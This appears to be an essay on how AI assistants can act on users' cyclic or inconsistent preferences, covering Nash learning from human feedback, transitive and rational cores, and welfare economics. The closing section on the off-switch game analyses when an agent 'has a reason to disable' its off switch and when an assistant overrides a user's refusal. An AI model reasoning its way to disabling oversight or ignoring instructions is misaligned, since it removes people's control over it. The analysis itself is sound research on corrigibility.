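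The conditions no longer require transitivity or independence. In the example, the user prefers A to B by 0.2. If we mix each equally with C, the comparison becomes (0.2 − 0.6 − 0.4)/4, or −0.2, so the user now prefers the mixture that contains B. Adding independence back restores expected utility.

Choices can still be consistent in another sense. Someone who picks a lottery from a menu should also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. And if they pick it from each of two menus, they should pick it from the menu of all mixtures of the two menus' items. Brandl and Brandt show that if every menu includes all mixtures of its items, choices meet both conditions exactly when they come from continuous and convex preferences, transitive or not.

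Brandl and Brandt use this result to answer the money pump argument. Fishburn had complained that the pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world, since it measures the loss in money. They add that the pump works by offering the options two at a time. An agent that could choose from all the mixtures at once would take its favourite and refuse every later exchange.

This protects the assistant only until the draw. If the lottery picks A, the assistant holds A and prefers C, so the broker can start again. The budget avoids this problem because it never resolves into a single proposal. An assistant that picks a fund by lottery needs a way to commit to the result, but refusing a straight swap for a fund the user prefers would break the rule.

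Dropping transitivity also removes an obstacle to combining people's preferences into a group's. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if a group's preferences must be transitive, respect unanimity, and compare any two options without regard to the others, then one person must dictate them. Brandl and Brandt show that without transitivity, only one method meets the other two conditions and treats everyone alike, which is to add up the majority margins and compare lotteries by φ.

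The method works only if each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome, no matter how much the outcomes differ. Such a person would swap a safe bond for a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of an extra dollar and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything, and few savers would want an assistant that reasoned this way.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability, so its behaviour is a lottery over answers. Developers usually train it with a reward model. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first of two answers to the second. Doubling this probability and subtracting 1 gives a φ, so a probability of 60 per cent becomes 0.2.

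They then look for a language model π* that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution wins at least half the time against every other model. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning when both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution is a maximal lottery if people choose at random when they are indifferent.

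During training, the current model writes one answer and an opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate serves as the reward. In Nash-MD, the main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original model from before training. With many older methods for such games, only the average of the model's past versions reaches equilibrium, so developers would have to store them all. With Nash-MD, the latest version of the model converges by itself, at least in the simplified setting the theory covers. It converges to a compromise between winning and staying close to the original model, so the result only approximates a maximal lottery.

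Munos and colleagues compare a model that maximises a reward score with the Nash solution, using a population of three types of people. Each type has one strict preference and is indifferent otherwise: the first prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and the third prefers answer 3 to answer 2. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, the reward-maximising model always gives answer 1. If the shares are 36, 32 and 32 per cent, it always gives answer 2. The Nash solution changes only slightly, from 35, 35 and 30 per cent for answers 1, 2 and 3 to 32, 32 and 36 per cent.

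### What a single score loses

No reward model can represent a majority cycle, and Liu and colleagues show that such cycles may be hard to avoid. If at least three labellers rank the answers according to a standard random model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. A Nash solution mixes at least three answers if there is no Condorcet winner, and otherwise picks one. With three labellers, the chance of a Condorcet winner is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so having a hundred times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely. This last result assumes a fixed limit on how many times more appealing one answer can be than another, which is doubtful for a question with one plainly correct answer.

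Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show this loss in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* by splitting preferences into a score part and a cyclic part. In the example with three funds, the score part gives A 0 and gives B and C 0.2 each, so on scores alone B and C each beat A by 0.2 and tie with each other. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.4. Adding the two parts gives back the original margins. A reward model keeps only the score, so it ranks A last, although the user prefers A to B and the maximal lottery gives A a probability of one third.

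Huang and colleagues apply this split to the log-odds of the preference probabilities and train a model with a separate output for each part. Their model, built on Google's small language model Gemma-2B-it, improved on the alternatives by 1.23 per cent on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They highlight its performance on questions with several equally good answers, which test whether a model can handle ties, not cycles.

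Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a real preference cycle, although with simulated people. They trained copies of another small Gemma model on 2,048 choices between colours. When the population's preferences formed a cycle, the copy trained towards a maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained on a reward score named green every time.

A score can also fail when there is no cycle. In another of their experiments, two of every five people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. A majority prefers blue to both other colours, but the reward-trained model almost always answered red because the standard training method acts like a points system. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. When the researchers removed green from the options, the same method chose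 blue.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to make Nash training more stable. A model that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle between strategies, as players do in rock-paper-scissors. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that simple self-play converges but finds that it may be unstable, and adds a correction that keeps each update close to the last. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

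*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. Its method, Best-of-Nash, samples several answers, uses a preference model to compare every pair, computes the equilibrium, and picks an answer at random from that equilibrium. Best-of-Nash and a faster variant clearly beat the untuned model on three datasets. On one of these, a summarisation task, they matched models that had received further training.

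Hosseini and colleagues prove that the method falls short of a true equilibrium by at most 3εC, on a scale from 0 to 1, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely answer. With 20 equally likely answers and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 0.6. A real language model can produce so many different answers that the bound is almost uninformative. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

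In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, a popular method. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge, which may have inflated the gains.

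These gains are little evidence of how the method handles cycles. In the practical version, a language model rates each answer with a number, and training uses pairs of answers whose ratings are far enough apart. Ratings can always be ranked, so the pairs from one round can't contain a cycle. The method is named after an equilibrium meant to handle intransitive preferences, but in practice the ratings remove any intransitivity before training starts.

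Equilibria can also be used to evaluate agents. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents NashEval, a method for finding the best agents for a particular prompt, task or group of users when voters disagree and their collective preferences may form cycles. NashEval treats every agent with a positive probability in the equilibrium as a winner. Each voter has compared only a few agents, so the method first estimates the missing margins and corrects the estimates for bias. It then learns to predict the equilibrium directly from the context. On simulated and real data, it consistently identified the best agents and was more robust than simpler estimates.

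Such robustness matters because a small change in margins can make the equilibrium jump. Suppose A's margin over B in the three-fund example shrinks to almost nothing. The maximal lottery then gives A about 40 per cent and B about 60 per cent. If the margin falls just below zero, B beats both other funds and gets 100 per cent. Ma and colleagues prevent such jumps by adding a penalty that makes the equilibrium unique and limits how fast it can change, but the result may no longer be exactly a maximal lottery.

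### Reversing the fewest preferences

A developer can also remove the cycle by giving the assistant the ranking that departs least from the user's preferences. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav draws preferences as arrows between options and looks for the ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows.

A closely related task, called the feedback arc set problem, is to find the smallest set of preferences whose reversal removes every cycle. The problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every long list of options. niplav's program tries every possible ranking, which means 5,040 rankings for seven options and more than two quintillion for twenty.

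A cycle often has several best repairs, all equally small. In the user's cycle, reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle, and each reversal puts a different fund on top. One of niplav's examples, with seven options, has 49 best repairs. In random samples, the average number of best repairs rose from about 4 with three options to 21 with five and 40 with six, partly because many of the preferences were missing.

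Strength of preference can break such ties. The user's weakest preference, at 0.2, is for A over B, so the developer reverses it and ranks the funds B, C, A. If the user then asks the assistant to choose between A and B, it buys B, although the user said they prefer A. This breaks the one-way rule. Deleting the preference instead doesn't help, because the other two preferences still put B above A by transitivity.

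A transitive agent must violate at least one of the user's preferences in each cycle, so ten cycles that share no pairs force at least ten violations. Minimal repair keeps the number of violations as low as possible but can't reduce it to zero.

### Filling in answers during elicitation

An assistant can also prevent cycles from appearing in the data. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* recommends a procedure that Jansen and colleagues proposed in 2022. After each answer, the assistant adds every preference that follows by transitivity, which gives the transitive hull of the answers so far. The assistant then asks only about pairs that the hull doesn't settle, so the final preferences must be transitive.

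This can save many questions. Twenty options form 190 pairs, but if the assistant happens to ask about the right neighbours, 19 answers determine the whole ranking. If the user has a cycle, however, the result depends on which questions come first:

| First two answers | Preference added | Final ranking | Preference overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C | C over A |
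| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A | A over B |
| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B | B over C |

Suppose the user mentioned last month that they prefer C to A. If the assistant now asks about A and B, then about B and C, and learns that the user prefers A to B and B to C, it will conclude that they prefer A to C. Given a choice between A and C, it will buy A, despite the user's stated preference. If the user has that preference but never mentioned it, the assistant still breaks the deference rule, and its records won't show that it did. A careless answer can do similar damage, because the assistant draws further conclusions from it and never asks the question that would expose the mistake.

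*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* defends the procedure by arguing that people accept transitivity as a principle and violate it mostly because they lose track of their options. This explanation may be true of a user who compares dozens of funds. It is less convincing for a user whose cycle comes from regret, and it doesn't apply to majority cycles, which arise without anyone losing track of their options.

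In the example, the assistant could ask one more question, about the third pair. It could then show the user the cycle and let them decide which preference, if any, to give up.

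## Keeping only preferences that hold in every comparison

If the user can't say which preference in a cycle to give up, the assistant can set aside every preference that the user's other choices call into doubt and obey only the rest. The deference rule then becomes a unanimity rule for a single person. Just as Harsanyi's agent prefers X to Y if everyone does, this assistant prefers X to Y if the user does in every comparison of some kind. The result depends on which comparisons count.

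### Options that the user never picks

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank X above Y if the user never picks Y when X is available. The comparisons are all the lists that contain both options, in all the circumstances in which the user might face them. Circumstances include the time of the choice, the option marked as the default, and any number the user has just seen. Let C(S, d) be the options the user is willing to pick from list S in circumstances d. Then:

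- X P* Y if and only if Y is not in C(S, d), for every S that contains both X and Y and for every d.

P* has no cycles, as long as the user picks something from every list and the records cover every finite list. Suppose P* ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. From a list of all three, the user couldn't pick B because A is available, or C because B is available, or A because C is available. They would therefore pick nothing, which contradicts the assumption that they pick something from every list. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

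But P* need not be transitive. Suppose the user picks fund A over B, B over C, and C over A, and picks A from a list of all three. The user never picks B when A is available, or C when B is available, so P* ranks A above B and B above C. It leaves A and C unranked, because the user picks each of them once when the other is available. An assistant whose preferences are transitive and agree with P* must still prefer A to C, so it will buy A when those are the only two options, although the user would pick C.

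P* itself never overrules the user in this way, because it never ranks another option on a list above the one the user picks from that list. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is also the fullest ranking with this property. If another relation ranks X above Y and P* doesn't, the user must sometimes pick Y from a list that contains X, and the other relation overrules that choice.

P* has no cycles because the records include choices from the longer lists. If they contained only choices between two funds, P* would be the user's original cycle, so this rule does not prevent cycles for an assistant that asks only about pairs.

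P* is sometimes the same as unanimity among several "selves". Suppose the user faces every list in every circumstance, and in each circumstance d, the user picks whatever maximises a utility function u_d. Then X ranks above Y if and only if u_d(X) is greater than u_d(Y) for every d. Bernheim and Rangel reach this result without assuming that one brain contains several decision makers.

Keeping only preferences that hold in every comparison can discard a lot, as it does for the adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place. If the day is treated as a circumstance of the choice and not as part of the outcome, no ranking of the three places survives, because each preference reverses on some day. But her preference for shorter walks holds every time if the length of the walk is part of the outcome. Bernheim and Rangel suggest counting a feature as part of the outcome if it would stay the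 same when someone else made the choice for her. The length of the walk passes this test, because it doesn't depend on who picks the place. They accept that other analysts may classify features differently.

### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, gives a rule that needs only choices between two options. He assumes that the person has a complete and transitive "true" preference, which mistakes distort. Write X ≽ Y if the user picks X over Y or is indifferent between them. X ranks at least as high as Y in the transitive core if two conditions hold for every option Z:

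- If Z ≽ X, then Z ≽ Y.
- If Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

In other words, replacing Y with X never worsens a comparison with a third option. Setting Z = X in the first condition gives X ≽ Y, so the core never reverses one of the user's strict preferences.

The core is always transitive. Suppose that, in the core, X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as W. If Z ≽ X, then Z ≽ Y because of the first ranking, and so Z ≽ W because of the second. If W ≽ Z, then Y ≽ Z because of the second ranking, and so X ≽ Z because of the first. Both conditions therefore hold for X and W, so X ranks at least as high as W in the core.

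In the three-fund cycle, no ranking survives. For A to rank above B, every fund at least as good as A would have to be at least as good as B. C is not, because the user prefers C to A but B to C. The other two preferences fail in the same way. A fund D that the user prefers to all three would rank above each of them. The first condition holds because no other fund is at least as good as D, and the second holds because D is at least as good as every fund. A, B and C would remain unranked among themselves.

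In an earlier version of *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2014) stresses that leaving the three funds unranked differs from treating them as equally good. A later method with more information could still rank unranked funds, whereas treating them as equally good already settles how they compare.

The transitive core can also keep preferences that belong to cycles. Suppose the user ranks five funds from first to fifth, except that they prefer the fifth to the first. Each of the ten preferences then belongs to a cycle. For example, the user prefers the second fund to the third, the third to the fifth, the fifth to the first, and the first to the second. A rule that dropped every preference in a cycle would leave nothing. The transitive core keeps the ranking of the second, third and fourth funds, because comparing them with any one other fund never contradicts it, and drops every comparison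 that involves the first or the fifth.

The core can also contain a preference where the user reports none. Suppose the person drinking the thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, prefers less sugar but notices only differences of more than 300 grains. They can't tell cup 100 from cup 101, but they prefer cup 100 to cup 401 and are indifferent between cup 101 and cup 401. Cup 401 is therefore at least as good as cup 101 but not as good as cup 100, so cup 101 can't rank as high as cup 100 in the core. Such indirect comparisons give the core the full order from least sugar to most. Nishimura proves this result more generally for people who overlook small differences in utility.

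### Six conditions that single out the core

Nishimura considers all methods that take a person's preferences between pairs and return a transitive ranking, possibly with gaps. If there are more than three options, the transitive core is the only method that meets six conditions:

- Prudence: X ranks at least as high as Y only if X ≽ Y.
- Principle of revealed preferences: if X ≽ Y and this preference belongs to no cycle, the ranking keeps it.
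- Neutrality: giving the options new names changes only the names in the ranking.
- Inverse: reversing all the person's preferences reverses the ranking.
- Downward consistency: if X ranks at least as high as Y given the choices from a large set of options, it still does given only the choices from a smaller set that contains both.
- Upward consistency: if X ranks at least as high as Y in every set of three options that contains them, it does so in the full set.

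These conditions explain why no preference survives in the three-fund cycle. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the cycle stays the same. By neutrality, a method that keeps A over B must also keep B over C and C over A. Transitivity then puts B over A, which violates prudence.

The principle of revealed preferences is harder to accept than it looks, because a cycle here may include ties. Nishimura applies the core to majority voting, and one of his examples, with numbers added, contains such a cycle. Suppose 49 people rank three funds in the order X, Z, Y, another 50 rank them Y, X, Z, and one ranks them Z, Y, X. Then Y beats X by 51 to 49, X beats Z by 99 to 1, and Z ties with Y, which completes the cycle.

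The core drops the ranking of Y over X. Nishimura sees this as an advantage, because all but one of the people put X first or second, while Y splits the group. But the core also drops the ranking of X over Z, which 99 people support, and keeps Y over Z, on which the group is tied. An assistant could have obeyed both majorities by ranking the funds Y, X, Z, so the core sometimes gives up strict preferences that a transitive agent could have obeyed.

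This method is more dependable when one option is better in every respect. If everyone prefers X to Y, the core of the majority's preferences ranks X above Y. If an option beats every other by majority vote, the core ranks it first. And if someone chooses as regret theory predicts, and one fund pays more than another in every state of the economy, the core of their preferences ranks the first fund higher.

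### Preferences that survive every mixture

P* has no cycles, but it may still violate independence, for example by keeping both of Allais's preferences.

The remedy is to keep a preference for X over Y only if it holds in every mixture. For every third lottery Z and every weight α above zero, the person must find the mixture of X and Z with weight α on X at least as good as the mixture of Y and Z with weight α on Y. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, call the preferences that pass this test the affine core, and show that it is the largest part of a person's preferences that satisfies independence. The core satisfies independence because mixing a mixture with another lottery gives another mixture, which the test already covers.

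Allais's two preferences can't both hold under every mixture. If they did, the earlier coin toss would make someone with transitive preferences prefer a lottery to itself.

If the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, neither preference passes the test. The changed cautious option can be turned into the changed bold one in many small, equal steps. The person prefers the end to the start, so at least one step must be an improvement. Except in the last few steps, each step replaces a small share of the original cautious option with an equal share of the original bold one. Continuity ensures that, if the steps are small enough, an improvement comes before those last few. So in some mixture the person prefers the original bold option, and the original preference fails. The same reasoning in the other direction eliminates the changed preference. An assistant that obeys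 only the preferences that survive doesn't have to choose between the two in Allais's example, but it learns nothing from either.

### Unanimity among utility functions

Preferences that pass both tests have a convenient form. The expected multi-utility theorem, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004, covers preferences that are transitive, satisfy independence, and persist in the limit when lotteries converge. If the prizes lie in a bounded range, such as sums of money from $0 to $1 million, there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that:

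- p is at least as good as q if and only if p·u ≥ q·u for every u in U.

The earlier user has no preference between the bond and the fund when the fund's chance of doing well is between 50 and 70 per cent. Two utility functions are enough to represent this user's preferences. Both give $9,000 a utility of 0 and $13,000 a utility of 1, but the first gives the bond's $10,300 a utility of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.7. At a 60 per cent chance, the fund has the higher expected utility under the first function and the bond has the higher expected utility under the second, so the user has no preference.

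The user now resembles two people with slightly different utility functions. An expected-utility agent obeys this user if it averages the two functions with positive weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the choice of weights is again arbitrary.

Schmeidler's theorem implies that such preferences cannot satisfy two continuity conditions at once. The multi-utility form satisfies the condition on limits but not the one requiring strict preferences to survive very small changes.

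### The rational core

A developer who wants both transitivity and independence can't always find a single largest part of the user's preferences that has both. In the three-fund cycle, we can keep A over B, B over C, or C over A. Each preference is transitive by itself, but adding a second would require a third that contradicts the user. The cycle therefore has three largest parts, and the developer has no reason to pick one over the others.

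Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok solve this by requiring the part they keep to fit with the rest of the user's preferences. If the user finds X at least as good as Y, and the kept part ranks Y at least as high as Z, then the user must find X at least as good as Z. The user must also find X at least as good as Z if the kept part ranks X at least as high as Y and the user finds Y at least as good as Z. The rational core is the largest part that fits in this way and satisfies independence. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove that it always exists, even if the original preferences are incomplete, and that it is transitive.

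They also show how to find it by taking the transitive core and then applying the mixture test. The fitting requirement is equivalent to Nishimura's two conditions, so every part that meets the requirement lies inside the transitive core. The mixture test then gives the largest part of the transitive core that satisfies independence.

Reversing the order can give a very different answer. Suppose an investor's best guess is that several states of the economy are equally likely, but they also consider other forecasts. They accept plan X over plan Y if, under some forecast, X's average payoff exceeds Y's by enough to cover a penalty that grows with the forecast's distance from the best guess. Mixing both plans with a third shrinks the difference between them but not the penalty. If we apply the mixture test first, only the best guess still counts, because it has no penalty, and we get a complete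 ranking by average payoff under that guess. In the correct order, X ranks above Y only if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some.

For Fishburn's theory, which gives each pair of lotteries a number φ, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok find a simple test. The rational core ranks p at least as high as q if and only if p does at least as well as q against every possible outcome. For the user whose margins were 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C, and 0.6 for C over A, A does better than B against A and against B but worse against C, so the core omits the preference for A over B. It doesn't rank any two different lotteries over the three funds either. The maximal lottery ties with every fund, so a lottery that does better than another against some funds must do worse against others.

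Suppose the user also prefers a fourth fund, D, to each of the others by 0.3. The transitive core ranks D above all the others, but the rational core ranks it above only A. It doesn't rank D above B because B beats C by 0.4, while D beats C by only 0.3. If two mixtures are each 90 per cent C, and the rest is D in the first and B in the second, φ is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.3 − 0.09 × 0.4 = −0.006, so the user prefers the mixture that contains B. For the rational core to rank D above all three funds, D would have to do at least as well against each fund as the others do, which means beating A by at least 0.6, B by at least 0.2 and C by at least 0.4. Securing independence can therefore prevent the assistant from ranking a fund above all the others, even when the user prefers it to each of them.

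If the user's preferences are continuous and small changes can always make an option slightly better or worse, the rational core has a multi-utility representation. If there are also finitely many outcomes, Aumann's theorem guarantees that at least one expected-utility agent can obey the rational core.

The rational core also excludes the conflict between prices and choices. In the earlier example, the user's choice between two bets and the prices they put on them formed a cycle with a sure $8, so the core excludes all three preferences. More generally, suppose the core ranks one bet at least as high as another. By transitivity, any sum of money that ranks at least as high as the first bet also ranks at least as high as the second, so the first can't have the lower price. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok prove this for continuous preferences in which better odds of more money always make a lottery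 more attractive.

### Sure preferences and revealed ones

An assistant that obeys only the rational core can still retain other information about the person's preferences. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes a person by two relations. The first contains the rankings the person is sure of, and is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The second, the revealed relation, contains what the person chooses from every pair, and is complete but may have cycles. The revealed relation must agree with the first wherever the first ranks a pair, and the two must together meet the condition that the rational core requires.

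They prove that every such description corresponds to a set of transitive rankings. The person is sure that X is at least as good as Y if every ranking in the set places X at least as high as Y, and may choose X over Y if at least one ranking does. For example, someone comparing two jobs may think about pay, then the commute, then the work itself, and accept a job as soon as one of these considerations supports it. Choices made this way can form cycles, but the person is still sure that they prefer a job that is better on every count.

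Nishimura and Ok also propose how such a person chooses from a list. The person first rejects every option that is surely worse than another. From the rest, the person keeps the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. In the three-fund cycle, this group contains all three funds.

### Too little left to act on

Rules that require unanimity become harder to satisfy as the records grow. Suppose the user prefers the bond to the fund but picks the fund by accident one time in ten. If the accidents are independent, the chance that the user picks the bond every time is about 12 per cent after 20 choices and about 0.5 per cent after 50. An assistant that applied P* to the raw records would probably be unable to rank the two, and would become less able to help as it saw more choices.

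Counting only what the user does most of the time would fix this, but it would bring back the adviser's cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also object that there is no single right way to count circumstances, and that a rare circumstance may be the one in which the person understands the options best.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that unanimity usually leaves a coarse ranking, which gets coarser with more data. They prefer to start with a theory of how the person's choices go wrong. For each possible true ranking, the theory lists the rankings that the person might display. The observer then looks for true rankings that could have produced all the recorded ones.

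A user sees three funds, A, B and C, in alphabetical order. On Mondays they pick C whenever it is available, and otherwise A. On Fridays they pick A whenever it is available, and otherwise C. Unanimity ranks A and C above B but can't rank them against each other. But the user may be taking the first fund that seems good enough and, if none does, going back to the best one. In that case, they pass over A on Mondays because it isn't good enough, and they end up with C, so C must be better than A. On Fridays they have lower standards and stop at A before they reach C. The only true ranking that fits this theory is C, then A, then B.

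Another theory is that people make small errors, which can only swap two neighbouring options. If someone ranks three parties left, centre, right once and centre, right, left another time, the only true ranking that fits both is centre, left, right. Unanimity would keep only the preference for the centre over the right.

The same method can overturn a preference that the person expresses every time. Suppose someone ranks four options C, B, A, D on one occasion and D, B, A, C on another, so B comes above A both times. Rubinstein and Salant consider the theory that anyone who reverses two options also reverses everything between them. Under that theory, only two true rankings fit the data: C, A, B, D and D, A, B, C. Both put A above B. An assistant that adopted this theory would be relying on a guess about the user's mind to buy A for someone who has always preferred B. This would break both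 the unanimity rule and the one-way rule.

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, also argue for theories of this kind, while acknowledging that these theories have their own problems. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, writes that researchers increasingly take this approach, modeling both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to choose unwisely.

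Critics doubt that there is always a true ranking to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the picture of a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists who use this picture assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how its mind works. The criticism also applies to Nishimura's reading of the transitive core, since he assumes a complete and transitive preference behind the mistakes. It doesn't apply to P*, which summarises choices without any assumption about what lies behind them.

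Mistakes are a problem for unanimity too, because it gives them the same weight as careful decisions. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a shopper who prefers strawberry jam to any one other flavour, and to buying nothing, but walks away when the shop offers thirty flavours. The shopper may not have wanted jam after all, or may have found the choice overwhelming. P* doesn't rank strawberry jam against buying nothing, and Bernheim and Rangel defend this because the choices alone support both explanations.

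Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices made by people who misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel would establish the misunderstanding from other evidence, such as a test of what the person knew or a study of how the brain processes information. With fewer choices that have to agree, the ranking can only become more complete.

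This could settle the case of the three funds. Suppose the assistant's records show that on Fridays the user never scrolled past A when it was listed. Then the Friday choices from lists containing A don't count, and the remaining choices rank the funds C, A, B. Rubinstein and Salant reach the same ranking by assuming a theory of how the user chooses. Bernheim and Rangel would need evidence of what the user saw, but they would never rank A above B for someone who always picked B while fully understanding the options.

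Some conflicts involve no misunderstanding. In January, the user decides to save a bonus due in June, but in June they decide to spend it on a holiday. The user may have been free of temptation in January, or they may have forgotten what a holiday is worth. Asking them in January which decision should count only produces another January decision. Bernheim and Rangel would keep both choices and leave saving and spending unranked.

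In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin tested two methods that use no theory of mistakes on standard data from laboratories and everyday life. The methods typically left little doubt about which option to select from each list. This is good evidence that unanimity can be informative when the records resemble theirs. But a person whose assistant follows them for years, through changes of mood, screen layout and circumstance, has many more chances to choose inconsistently.

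## Agents that must learn, and may change, what humans prefer

An assistant can follow a deference rule only if it knows what the user prefers. When it doesn't know, it can act on its best guess or leave the decision to the user. The assistant's actions may also change what the user prefers.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot's choice between guessing what a human prefers and asking her. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. Switching off is worth 0 to her, but the robot doesn't know how much the action is worth.

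Suppose the assistant thinks a trade is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Trading at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant waits, the user will allow the trade if it is worth +10 and stop it if it is worth −10, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The assistant therefore waits. Trading at once would also break the one-way rule with probability 0.4, because the user prefers the assistant off when the trade is worth −10.

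Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Its advantage is the smaller of its gain over switching off (here 6) and its gain over acting at once (here 4).

The result depends on the human's decision reflecting what she wants. If a coin toss decided whether the trade went ahead, waiting would be worth 1 on average and trading at once would be worth 2, so the assistant would do better not to wait. An agent that treats the use of its off switch as random therefore has a reason to disable it.

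Suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε, or 6 − 10ε, which is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4, the probability that the assistant would be wrong to trade. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that favours acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. If the assistant becomes 95 per cent sure that the trade is good, the user's error rate has to be below 5 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

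In their own model of mistakes, people err less often when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty about the action's value favours waiting for her decision, as long as her decisions respond to that value. A strong expectation that the action is good or bad favours deciding without her.

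Designers might therefore want to make the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. But a more uncertain robot is worse at picking which action to propose, and the loss grows with the number of actions available. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calls the assumptions about normal distributions and human error unrealistic and aims to give a fully game-theoretic analysis.

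### When deferring doesn't pay

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the original result depends on three strong assumptions about the agent: that it has perfect access to the human's preferences, maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

He tests the assumption about access with an example adapted from Russell. An assistant called Rob is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90 to her, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice answers truthfully, the expected value is 0.9 × 45, or 40.5, which is only half a point more.

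Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking and then doing as she says is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob does better not to ask once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

Rob would still lose nothing by listening to Alice if it could then do as it liked. But if her answers are misleading 2 per cent of the time, Rob will book the hotel even if she says no, because there is still about a 16 per cent chance that she wants it. She would gain 45 on average if she does and lose only 5 if she doesn't, so booking has an expected value of about 2.8. An agent can therefore value information about people's preferences and still ignore their instructions.

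A defender could reply that an agent should overrule people who are likely to be mistaken. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is fine if its initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare developers from specifying human preferences correctly, and they now have to specify the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences instead. Getting those beliefs wrong could be disastrous if the agent is considering something irreversible, such as a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange.

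Whether Rob breaks the deference rule depends on what counts as Alice's preference. If her preference is what she would judge best, Rob can override her refusal without breaking the rule, as long as Rob is right that she refused by mistake. If her preference is what she chooses, Rob breaks the rule every time it overrides her, so only this definition gives her reliable control over Rob.

Neth's objection to expected utility concerns agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as in Buchak's theory. Such agents sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. Many people are cautious in this way and may want their assistants to be too. An assistant that copies its user's Allais choices violates independence, so the usual proof that information is worth having does not apply to it.

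The proof also requires agents to be certain that they will update by conditionalization: after learning E, they give every claim the probability they previously gave it assuming E. Conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so real agents can only approximate it. Neth points out that an agent with any doubt about its own updating will face some situation in which it should refuse free information.

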